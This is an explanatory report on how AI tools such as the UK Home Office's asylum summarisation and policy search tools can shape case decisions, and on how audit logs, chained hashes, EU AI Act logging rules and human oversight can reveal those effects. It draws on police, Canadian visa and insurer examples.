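# Audit logs and user oversight as ways to detect unintended effects of AI on case outcomes

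## How does an AI output come to affect the outcome of a case?

Courts, asylum offices, benefit agencies and child protection services decide cases about individual people, such as whether a claimant gets refugee status, whether a defendant waits for trial in custody, or whether a social worker investigates a family. Many of these bodies now give their decision-makers material produced by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An official usually still issues the decision, and authorities tend to promise two safeguards, which are that the software logs what happens and that a person checks its output. Both are meant to catch unintended effects on decisions, among other things. How well they can do so depends on how the software affects the official's decision.

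The *case outcome* is the authority's final decision in a person's case, such as whether to grant an application, detain the person or open an investigation. An *AI output* is what an AI system gives to the person handling the case. There are five kinds. A score is a number or grade. For example, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had a tool that automatically assigned risk scores to visa applicants from certain countries, but scrapped it in 2020 after a legal challenge, according to Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*. A recommendation names an action, such as "detain" or "investigate". A summary condenses documents in the file. A search answer is text generated in response to an official's typed question. Draft text is wording that the official may use in a letter or judgment. *Asylum* (Norris, 2025), a written answer to Parliament by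 the Home Office minister Alex Norris, mentions a letter-writing assistant then in development for asylum caseworkers.

The *user* is the official, judge, police officer or clinician who works with the output and decides or prepares the case. The claimant is not a user, even though the output is about her. *User oversight* means that the user checks the output and has the power to correct or reject it. An official who reads a score but cannot depart from it is not exercising user oversight.

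The software automatically keeps an *audit log*, a time-ordered record of what the system and its users did, for example that a user opened a summary at 10:42 and closed it at 10:55. This is separate from the *decision record*, which holds the reasons and the result that the user enters for the case file. The user writes the decision record knowing that someone may challenge it, and may not mention the AI system in it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats automated decision-making as a process with technical and organisational parts, in which people act on what the organisation's systems give them, and considers what records suit each part. This approach seems right, because the software's contribution to a decision is hard to separate from the official's afterwards.

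### Two tools in UK asylum casework

A person who seeks refugee status in the UK must have a well-founded fear of persecution. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, sets out how officials test this. They first ask, on the balance of probabilities, whether the claimant has a characteristic that would cause her to fear persecution and whether she does fear it. They then ask whether there is a reasonable likelihood that she would face persecution on return, without protection. Officials base their answers on what the claimant said at interview and on information about the country she fled, and the Home Office now has an AI tool for each.

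Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) uses a large language model, a type of software trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text, to produce a short summary of the transcript of a claimant's asylum interview. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the official who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview, so he may know the claimant only from documents. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat interface that answers officials' questions about countries. It finds and summarises material from the department's Country Policy and Information Notes, the public documents that officials use to assess whether a country is safe for return, and from the department's answers to specific requests for country information.

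Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported that ACS used a GPT-4-based model, citing documents that campaigners obtained under freedom of information law. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* identifies the model behind both ACS and APS as OpenAI's GPT-4o, supplied through Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. APS reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. ACS followed in April 2026, and Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, described it as operational as of 27 April.

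The stated purpose of ACS and APS is to save time. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 cases were waiting for an initial decision. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in pilots between May and December 2024, officials using ACS reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, and officials using APS saved 37 minutes per case on country research.

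### From output to outcome

An AI output can affect the outcome of a case in at least four ways, only one of which looks much like a machine making the decision.

An AI output can affect a case when the user adopts its recommendation. Suppose a benefit agency's software marks a claim "investigate", and the officer, who has forty more claims to get through before the weekend, opens an investigation even though he could have declined to. Neither asylum tool recommends granting or refusing a claim, but a search answer can come close to a recommendation when the claim depends on a single question about a country. If the official asks whether the police there protect women from violent husbands, and the generated answer is that they generally do, that answer provides most of the grounds for a refusal.

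Summaries affect outcomes differently, by leaving out or recasting facts. In another constructed case, a claimant explains thirty-one pages into the transcript that she spent eight months in a second city before leaving her country, and that she never went outside there because her husband's cousins were looking for her. The summary reads "lived in a second city for eight months before departure". This is accurate, but it suggests that she could live safely in that city, and a refugee has to be unable to live safely in any part of her own country.

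The legal opinion lists several ways a language model can get a summary wrong. It can fabricate information, focus on the beginning and end of a long text and overlook the middle, misjudge what is relevant, or misinterpret an ambiguous phrase. It may also miss what a speaker only implies, which is probably serious in asylum interviews, and it tends to be less accurate about cultures that are little covered in English-language training text. These points come from general research on language models, not tests of ACS, so they are reasons to check the tool for these faults but don't show how often it has them.

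An early output can affect how the user reads everything after it, even if he reads every page. In another constructed case, a summary opens by describing the claim as a dispute over family land, which is partly correct. The official then reads the full transcript and misses no facts, but he takes threats from a local party boss as part of the land dispute. A reader who had not seen the summary might have taken them as persecution for political opinion. Users in the Home Office pilot praised the ACS summary for orientating them to the basis of the claim.

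Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to produce case outlines, timelines and lists of the issues in dispute, which can go into decision templates. Their instructions bar them from using it for analysis, and the courts service says the AI plays no part in weighing evidence or arguments. But identifying the issues in dispute is a fair part of analysing a case, so the distinction between permitted uses and analysis looks less clear in practice than in the instructions.

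The remaining route is ranking, where the output determines which cases anyone examines. For example, a fraud unit might have staff to open 200 files a month and software that sorts 10,000 claims by suspicion (these figures are also invented). The claimant ranked 201st gets an outcome, "no investigation", without any official having looked at her file. User oversight can't detect unintended effects on cases below the cutoff, because no user sees them. The UK Home Office uses a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to prioritise and assess cases, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a Guardian report.

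Any ranking also depends on which factors it includes. Undark's *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees*, an opinion article by the researcher Mona Hedaya, describes an older, non-AI scheme in Jordan that profiles refugee households by income, debt, health, housing and caregiving burdens to help direct aid. Hedaya argues that agencies find it harder to act on hardship that falls outside those categories, even when it is urgent.

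### When an effect is unintended

The *influence* of an AI output is the difference between the decision made with it and the one that would have been made without it. Influence is not a fault in itself, since an authority that pays for a risk score presumably wants the score to change some decisions. An effect is unintended when the authority did not mean to produce it, as when a claim fails because the decisive sentence came in the middle of a long transcript.

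This is a fairly strict standard for the asylum tools. The Home Office presented them as aids to efficiency and reported that they did not appear to improve or worsen the quality of decisions in the pilots. Nobody proposed that ACS should alter who gets refugee status, so any regular shift in outcomes, in either direction, would count as unintended. The department named biased outcomes for different groups and officials relying too much on the tool as unintended consequences to watch for.

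An unintended effect can help the person concerned. A summary might omit a discrepancy between two dates that would have led the official to doubt the claimant's credibility, and she might then get refugee status. Whether that is a good result depends on whether her account was true. A summary might also put on its first page a detail that a tired reader would have missed on page 44. Asylum decisions have plenty of room for improvement. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that only 52% of them met the Home Office's own standards in its internal checks in 2024, and that the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, noted "significant or fail errors" in 42% of sampled decisions from the twelve months to May 2025. A fair assessment of AI's effect on asylum decisions has to use that record as its baseline and examine grants as well as refusals.

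An AI output can contain an error without affecting the outcome of a case. The Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts prosecutions in England and Wales, opposed two extradition appeals with a document that cited two nonexistent court cases. Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the service said the citations had probably come from AI, and that the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document. The errors were discovered before the hearing, and the judge found that they did not affect his judgment.

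The Home Office refused a Moroccan woman's UK asylum claim based on a Country Policy and Information Note dated July 2021, and a judge relied on the same note in rejecting her appeal. On 14 July 2026, another judge, in the upper tribunal, concluded that the note appears never to have existed, according to Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum*, which recounts the Guardian's reporting. Neither the official nor the first judge had caught the false reference. AI is suspected of inventing the note, but this has not been established; The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office’s Alleged AI Use After Fake Evidence Cited* calls the AI use "alleged".

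### What ministers promise and what critics answer

The department says the tools do not decide claims. Norris (2026), in another answer titled *Asylum*, cites the "human in the loop" principle, under which a person stays in charge of the decision and officials cannot use either tool by itself to decide a claim. The minister has also set safeguards, including a requirement that officials read all the evidence and case notes specific to the claimant before they decide. Reviewers regularly check interviews and decisions under a framework that covers whether the official considered every document submitted in support of the claim. For APS, specialists also continue testing, and caseworkers receive training and can report errors to a dedicated inbox. In April 2026 the department was setting out the same approach to evaluation and feedback for ACS.

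Critics reply that having a human sign off the final decision does not address how the tools shape what the caseworker sees. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by Open Rights Group with SOAS University of London, argues that both tools do this by generating text that the caseworker reads before deciding. The legal opinion similarly objects that the tools create new text, whereas an index would only point to existing text, and that they may filter out crucial information.

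The two sides are partly talking about different things. The department's claim is about who decides, and the critics' is about what that person has in mind when deciding, so both could be right. Norris came close to granting this in April 2026, when he wrote that AI provides information that "further informs outcomes", since information that informs an outcome can presumably change it. In June, the phrase in a later *Asylum* answer was "can further inform choices" (Norris, 2026).

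They do collide over reading. If every official reads the whole transcript with care, an omission in the summary should do little damage, although a misleading frame still might. How much care is left after a summary is less clear. The 23 minutes that ACS saved in the pilot amounted to 32% of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies a usual time of about 72 minutes. Some of that saving may be harmless, since an official who comes back to a file after weeks away does need a refresher. But those are 23 minutes fewer with the claimant's own words. (The participants logged their cases themselves, in units that the department had not chosen to be representative, so the figure is rough.)

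Caseworkers can also read the evidence without checking the AI output against it. Alsherif and Deen note that no rule requires them to verify an output against the original source. In the pilot, the designers had left references to the transcript out of the ACS summary to keep the tool technically simple, so such a check would have been laborious. Specialists had reviewed each summary and withdrawn the faulty ones before the pilot users saw them. The line about eight months in a second city could mislead even an official who went through every stage of the process in the usual order. None of those interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, or could, but their reason, that it replaces no stage in the process, does not rule this out.

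The other safeguards have similar limits. In the constructed land-dispute case, if a reviewer asked whether the official had considered all the documents, the truthful answer would be yes. The inbox depends on a caseworker noticing something wrong. The claimant is best placed to notice, but Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that claimants do not learn that AI played any part.

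Logging and user oversight together have to establish whether an AI output affected a particular case and whether there is a pattern across cases, such as a greater effect on one nationality than another or an effect that follows a software change. They also have to establish whether anyone will be held accountable for any effect.

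## What does an audit log record, and what does the law require it to record?

An audit log can help answer these questions only if the software records the right events as they happen. The case, staff and times in the example log below are invented, and the log isn't modelled on the Home Office's records. It follows the case of the claimant who spent eight months indoors in a second city, from her interview transcript to the refusal of her claim. Every entry except the first carries her case number, K-2207.

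| No. | Time | Who or what | What the constructed log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 June, 18:00 | Administrator A02 | Replaces prompt version 11 with version 12 in the summary tool, for all cases |
| 2 | 3 June, 09:12 | Interviewer B07 | Stores the interview transcript, 52 pages |
| 3 | 3 June, 09:14 | Summary tool | Model version 4.1, prompt version 12. Input: the transcript. Output: the full text of the summary, including "lived in a second city for eight months before departure" |
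| 4 | 9 June, 10:42 | Official C14 | Opens the summary |
| 5 | 9 June, 10:55 | Official C14 | Closes the summary and opens the transcript |
| 6 | 9 June, 11:44 | Official C14 | Closes the transcript. Last page displayed: 52 |
| 7 | 9 June, 11:50 | Search tool | Model version 4.1, prompt version 6. Input: C14's question whether a woman can live alone in the second city. Output: the full text of the answer and the name of the country note behind it |
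| 8 | 9 June, 13:20 | Official C14 | Pastes ten words from the summary into the decision letter |
| 9 | 9 June, 13:26 | Official C14 | Edits the pasted words: inserts "safely" after "lived" |
| 10 | 9 June, 14:31 | Official C14 | Decision: refuse. Reason: "The claimant lived safely in a second city for eight months and can return there." |

The *prompt* is the set of standing instructions that the tool sends to the language model along with each transcript. In this example, the change from version 11 to version 12 reduced the page limit for each summary from two to one.

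### Four layers of record

The ten entries belong to four layers, which an office may well keep in different places and under different managers.

The *system log* records the software's inputs, its outputs and the version that produced them (entries 2, 3 and 7). It needs the full text of each output because a language model can word its summary differently each time it runs on the same transcript, and suppliers retire old models. If entry 3 contained only "summary produced", nobody could later recover the summary C14 had in front of him.

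Entries 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 make up the *interaction log*, which records what the user did on the screen. It also records an employee's working day minute by minute, so staff may reasonably object to it.

The *version history* shows which model, prompt and source documents were in use at a given time. Entry 1 is part of this history. It has no case number, so a lawyer who asks for everything logged under K-2207 won't receive it, even though the one-page limit may be why the husband's cousins dropped out of the summary. Source documents need a version history too. A complete history of the UK's country notes should have quickly shown whether the July 2021 note in the Moroccan woman's case had ever existed.

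Entry 10 holds the *decision record*. The software adds the time and the user, but C14 wrote the reason, and he doesn't mention the summary or the search tool. He also used the word "safely", which came from neither the summary nor the claimant. Someone who reads only the decision record might assume that the claimant said it.

### How chained hashes reveal a changed entry

*Chained hashes* can reveal that someone has altered a log, as an office facing an appeal may be tempted to do. For example, an administrator might go back to entry 3 and add "where she stayed indoors" to the stored summary, so that the fault appears to be C14's rather than the tool's.

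A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, its hash, which serves as a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma produces a quite different one. With a good function, nobody can in practice construct a second text to match a given fingerprint. In a chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the fingerprint before it:

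$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the text of entry $n$, $h_{n-1}$ is the fingerprint of the previous entry and $H$ is the hash function. Since $h_{n-1}$ depends on every entry before entry $n$, so does $h_n$.

For the constructed log, this works as follows:

1. On 3 June the software combines the text of entry 3 with the fingerprint of entry 2 and stores the result, 91ce. (The fingerprints here are invented and much too short. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.)
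2. It uses 91ce to calculate the fingerprint of entry 4, and continues in this way up to entry 10, whose fingerprint is e6b2.
3. That evening the office sends e6b2 to someone outside its control, such as the appeal tribunal.
4. When the appeal comes up, the tribunal takes the log as it now stands, recalculates every fingerprint from entry 1 and compares the results.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change to entry 3 |
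|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5d07 | 5d07 |
| 3 | 91ce | 2a4f |
| 4 | 7c1e | d830 |
| 10 | e6b2 | 08c9 |

The fingerprints match up to entry 2 and differ from entry 3 onwards, so the tribunal knows where the first change is, but it can't recover the original text unless someone kept a copy.

A careful administrator would replace the stored fingerprints as well. The log would then be consistent again, and only the tribunal's copy of e6b2 would reveal the change. So a chain is weak protection against the organisation that runs it if nobody else holds a fingerprint. Without an outside fingerprint, the organisation could also remove entries from the end of the log, leaving a shorter chain with no visible break.

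Fingerprints, however they are arranged, can't reveal an event that the software never logged. Suppose that C14 also pasted the transcript into a chatbot on his own phone at 12:30 and asked whether the claim looked credible. The office's software made no entry for this, so all ten entries still match their fingerprints. The fingerprints also can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a colleague was using C14's login that morning, the log names the wrong person and the fingerprints still match.

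### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires what it calls high-risk AI systems to keep logs, including some that authorities use in asylum, migration and border control. The Act probably doesn't bind the Home Office, because it covers organisations outside the EU only if they supply systems there or if someone uses the output there (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up text of the Act). It is still relevant because an asylum office in an EU country could well have similar tools, and because it shows what one large legislature thought worth recording.

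The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If an asylum office has a summary tool built around a purchased language model and puts it into service under its own name, the office would probably be both provider and deployer.

The basic duty is short. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

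- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer to monitor how it operates.

All three are about how the system behaves. The article doesn't mention reconstructing an individual decision, and for most systems it doesn't list the fields to record, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A one-page limit on summaries might not qualify, even though it mattered to the claimant in K-2207.

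The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) gives the matching duty for providers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control.

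Six months is short for an asylum case. An office that kept its logs only for that minimum could delete entry 3 of the constructed log on 3 December, perhaps before anyone had heard the claimant's appeal. In the Moroccan woman's case, the missing country note came to light only after a first appeal had failed. A retention period appropriate to the purpose of an asylum tool should presumably cover the time for appeals, but the Act doesn't say so, and the office is the first to judge what is appropriate.

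These retention duties also cover only what the AI system generates. On a plain reading, that includes entries 3 and 7. The transcript viewer and the letter editor are ordinary office software, so the Act doesn't obviously require anyone to keep entries 6, 8 and 9, which record much of C14's own work.

### A summary tool may not count as high-risk

Whether the Act requires a log in K-2207 depends on how the Act classifies the summary tool. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* treats a system that assesses whether an asylum seeker's account is plausible as high-risk. But a system that only transcribes interviews, translates the transcripts or produces neutral summaries for the file can qualify for an exception for preparatory tasks, as long as it doesn't advise on next steps or suggest outcomes. A tool that qualifies is not high-risk, so Article 12 doesn't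 apply to it.

The Commission rules out the exception for a system that introduces elements the applicant never stated, assesses credibility or links her statements to the legal framework. A summary that begins by describing the claim as a land dispute arguably comes close to making such a link. Language models also sometimes fabricate details, and the examples don't settle whether occasional, unintended fabrication would disqualify a tool. None of the examples concerns a search tool for country information, so it is even less clear whether the exception covers a tool like the Home Office's APS.

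Checking whether a summary tool stays neutral requires comparing many of its summaries with the transcripts, but the exception removes the duty to log those summaries. The provider must still document why it considers the tool exempt, and national authorities can ask for that document, but the provider writes it before the tool goes on the market. In July 2026, the law firm Paul Weiss described the Commission's guidelines on classification as still a draft, so the scope of the exception may change.

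### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those in asylum and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The stated reasons are delays in technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The regulation does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

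The Act generally exempts systems already in service before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An EU asylum office that introduced a high-risk tool this autumn could therefore use it for almost four years before the Act required a log.

### Whose name has to be in the log

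Article 12 sets minimum log contents for one type of system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database, as when police use a station camera to find a wanted man. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

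The Act's logging rules require the name of the person who checked an output only for remote biometric identification. They don't require it for a risk score, a summary or a recommendation to refuse asylum. The biometric requirement refers to a rule in the European Commission's *Article 14* that at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It is unclear whom the log would then have to name.

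The Act does require oversight of other high-risk systems. Deployers must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who must be able to disregard or reverse an output. But an office could comply by naming C14's whole team in a staffing plan. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that an organisational chart does not amount to oversight. It says the evidence should include the named reviewer, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This advice is sensible but goes beyond what Article 12 requires. Deployers must also tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and the Act gives some of them a right to an explanation, but neither rule adds to what the log must record.

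### Two draft standards

Two draft technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and relates it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that a provider that follows the European standard would be presumed to comply with the Act, so the standard may matter more in practice than Article 12.

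Neither standard was final in early June 2026. National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and Smith reported on 5 June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* also lists it as a final draft, while DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for it, still lists it as a project. The European draft, dated May 2026, had reached the earlier enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and the text can still change.

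The table of contents in the public preview of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows Article 12 closely. It has separate headings for events that help to analyse hazards, events that may indicate a substantial modification, events for monitoring by the provider and events for monitoring by the deployer. Another heading covers log protection, which Article 12 doesn't mention, so the standard may end up requiring something like chained hashes. "Natural persons involved in review" appears only among the headings for remote biometric identification, as in the Act.

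*EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German technology association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. That draft called for log entries during routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight (interventions by users or operators). The entries would contain error codes, severity levels, retries, time stamps and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

This would be a good specification for finding out why a system crashed, but it fits K-2207 less well. A summary that leaves out the cousins triggers no error code, because the software ran normally. And if the log records human oversight only when the user intervenes, it would contain no oversight entry for C14, who accepted the summary as it stood, or for a user who checked the summary carefully and found nothing wrong.

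### Records of the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues propose a broader approach, which they call *reviewability* and take from English administrative law. Under that law, a court reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the official reached it properly, not whether the result was right. The court checks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, and made the decision personally, even if after taking advice. It can examine most of this without knowing how a language model works, but it needs records of much more than the model.

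They divide the process into four stages, which begin long before the first entry in the constructed log and continue after the last. The right-hand column below applies their stages to K-2207.

| Stage | Steps | What the constructed log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the office wanted summaries, and which risks it accepted |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | How often the tool left out important facts in tests, and in what kinds of claim |
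| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | C14's training, how the screen presented the summary, and what happened to the claimant after the refusal |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who later checked the case, and what the claimant's lawyer received |

People make some of the most important choices early, such as the decision in the Home Office's pilot to leave references to the transcript out of the ACS summaries. A log of a single case would not show that anyone had made that choice. Cobbe and colleagues call it "unwitting opacity" when the people who build and run a system don't think to record such choices, perhaps because they don't realise that anyone will need a record of them.

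They want records from the stage at which officials use the system to cover its inputs and outputs, the information users see, and how the system presents that information. They insist that the records show what actually happens, since day-to-day practice tends to differ from written procedure. This matters for the UK's asylum tools because one of the minister's main safeguards is a requirement that officials read all the evidence, and a copy of that requirement in the file doesn't show whether they read it.

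Cobbe and colleagues argue against logging everything. Their test is whether records are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will review them. Logging everything takes a great deal of storage, and reviewers may not find what they need in it. It can also endanger the people in the files. The constructed log, for example, contains the whereabouts of a woman whose husband's cousins were looking for her, and each extra copy gives them another chance to find out where she is.

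Recording too little can also mislead a reviewer about who or what is to blame. A reviewer who saw only the system log for K-2207 would find a misleading summary followed by a refusal and would probably blame the tool, while one who saw only entry 9 would probably blame C14.

Reviewability is a framework rather than a set of rules, so each organisation decides what is relevant. This is a weakness when an organisation wants to avoid scrutiny. But reviewability treats the official's part in the decision as something to record, while Article 12 covers it only minimally.

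### The entry at 10:41

The constructed log has no entry recording C14's view of the claim before he opens the summary at 10:42, and none of these rules requires one. Article 14 requires that users be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but it doesn't require anyone to record what users thought beforehand. No heading in the European draft standard mentions such a record. Cobbe and colleagues come closest because they call for recording the human part of the process, but they don't list the user's earlier view either.

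The Act also does not require a deployer to keep the AI's first draft alongside the official's final text, although California requires this for police reports drafted by AI. The constructed log includes entries 8 and 9 as a design choice.

There are practical reasons for leaving out an entry at 10:41. C14 would need to read the transcript before he had a view worth recording, which would use up most of the time the summary is supposed to save. He might also write something bland, knowing that the claimant's lawyer could one day read his first impression. And an official who changes his mind after seeing a summary may have a good reason, such as a detail he had missed. Still, the log of K-2207 contains only the decision C14 made with the summary, so it can't by itself show how much the summary influenced that decision.

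## What can a log show about a single case?

The log of K-2207 probably holds more than most organisations keep about a case. Journalists, lawyers and legislators have forced the disclosure of some details from three real sets of records, kept by American police departments, Canada's immigration department and an American health insurer. Only the police use software that everyone agrees is AI, but the other two sets also record computer-assisted work and are hard to interpret in the same ways.

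### Police reports drafted by Draft One

Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, uses a variant of ChatGPT to draft incident reports from the audio, but not the video, of an officer's camera. The officer should then correct the draft, add relevant details that nobody said aloud, and sign a statement that he has reviewed it. Prosecutors may rely on the report, so it can matter a good deal whether a sentence like "the subject made a threatening gesture" came from the officer or the software.

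In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, reported that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a police report had been written by Draft One, Axon's AI drafting tool. Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version, and the text disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports that had started as AI drafts. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because its reports carried a disclosure that staff could search for. EFF later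 warned that an officer whose testimony contradicted his own report could blame the AI, and that nobody could easily disprove it.

California passed a law on this, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires a police department to keep the first draft, meaning the text the AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the official report. The department must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the report. When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that departments would have to get a changed version of Draft One, find their own way to save drafts, or do without the product.

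Axon changed the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting that retains the original draft, which an administrator can download as plain text. New log entries record when the software finishes a draft and when someone downloads or deletes one. The setting is off by default, so departments in states without such a law may well still keep no drafts. Even with the setting on, Draft One does not save the edited versions, so a reviewer can compare the first draft with the final report but can't see the steps in between.

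A larger gap is that Draft One doesn't store the officer's own input. Before it writes the draft, he can type or dictate extra details or, if his department allows it, skip the footage and supply only his own account. Draft One works his words into the draft, but the log shows only whether he used this option. Suppose a retained draft contains the sentence "the man reached towards his waistband", and nobody on the recording mentions a waistband. The officer may have dictated this detail, or the model may have invented it. A reader can't tell which from the retained draft, although much of the reason for keeping it was to separate the officer's words from the software's.

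Departments can bar Draft One for certain kinds of incident, and by default it is unavailable for felonies (serious crimes) and for incidents where the officer made an arrest. The log also records the incident type, the charge level and whether there was an arrest with each request, so a supervisor can see if the software blocked an officer's request and he then changed the incident type and got a draft. This is a good reason to question him, though he may only have been correcting a wrong click.

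A missing signature doesn't show that the officer kept the draft out of the report. In one version of the software, an officer can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before having to sign.

### Chinook and the official file

Canadian visa officers use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, which displays applicant information from the main case system of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) in a more convenient layout. In a briefing note, *LANG* (2022), IRCC denies that Chinook uses AI or recommends decisions. A sample study in December 2020 found that Chinook made officers 18–30% more efficient.

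Chinook stores no data, which the department presents as a protection for applicants' privacy. Officers must record their decisions in the main system, where some traces of Chinook also end up. Colleagues can set up keywords that alert an officer to a risk or an urgent application, and IRCC's *CIMM* (2022), a second briefing note, explains that these appear in the notes on the application, with "N/A" where there were none. But anything an officer wrote in the spreadsheet and did not transfer would presumably be lost. In April 2022, an MP asked in the House of Commons whether the department kept officers' notes about decisions made while using Chinook (openparliament.ca, 2022).

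A Federal Court case might have settled whether such a loss matters. Abigail Ocran, who lived in Ghana, applied to study business administration at a college in Calgary. According to Immigration News Canada, the officer refused her for two reasons that appear to contradict each other: her family ties to Canada might keep her from leaving when her permit expired, and the person paying for her studies was too remote a connection. Working notes might have shown why he gave both.

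When an applicant challenges a refusal, the department sends the court a certified record of the material behind the decision. Ocran's challenge was the test case for whether that record is complete when the officer has used Chinook. The court dismissed it on 10 February 2022 after considering whether the officer's decision was reasonable. It did not decide whether the record was complete because, according to the department, the parties did not directly dispute the point. The department took the judgment to indicate that using Chinook "does not lead to indefensible decisions". This seems a generous reading, since upholding one refusal on the official file does not involve examining what the tool left out of that file.

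### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to check whether a billed test or treatment matches a diagnosis for which Cigna considers it medically necessary. If it doesn't, a company doctor signs the denial. In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to internal documents. At that rate, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours.

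This average is strong evidence that the doctors did not open patients' files, as former employees also said. But it is calculated over batches, so it doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim. A doctor who spent a minute on one claim and then signed it along with forty-nine unread ones would have the same average.

The average also doesn't show that the denials were wrong. Cigna replied that PxDx is simple code-matching without algorithms or AI, that it covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, and that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. Patients have already had the treatment when PxDx checks the claim. If the list of acceptable diagnoses is sound, a quick signature may do little harm in most cases. It did harm at least one patient, a Maryland man whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to pay for. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor who read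 his medical record found the test justified. Cigna also said that its medical directors "review" the claims that don't match, but an average of 1.2 seconds is hard to reconcile with a review.

Time figures need careful reading even when the organisation produced them. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) examined spreadsheets that gave a "handle time" for other kinds of review, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna called this the average time its doctors took, but a former Cigna doctor and others said it was the most time they should take. The spreadsheets also gave each doctor a score. The reporters multiplied each doctor's number of cases by the handle times, divided by the hours worked, and matched the score exactly for 87% of the doctors. If their formula is right, the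 score came from counting cases and doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any of them. Cigna said that the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate and that their formula might be too, but did not explain how. ProPublica's report doesn't explain how Cigna calculated the 1.2 seconds.

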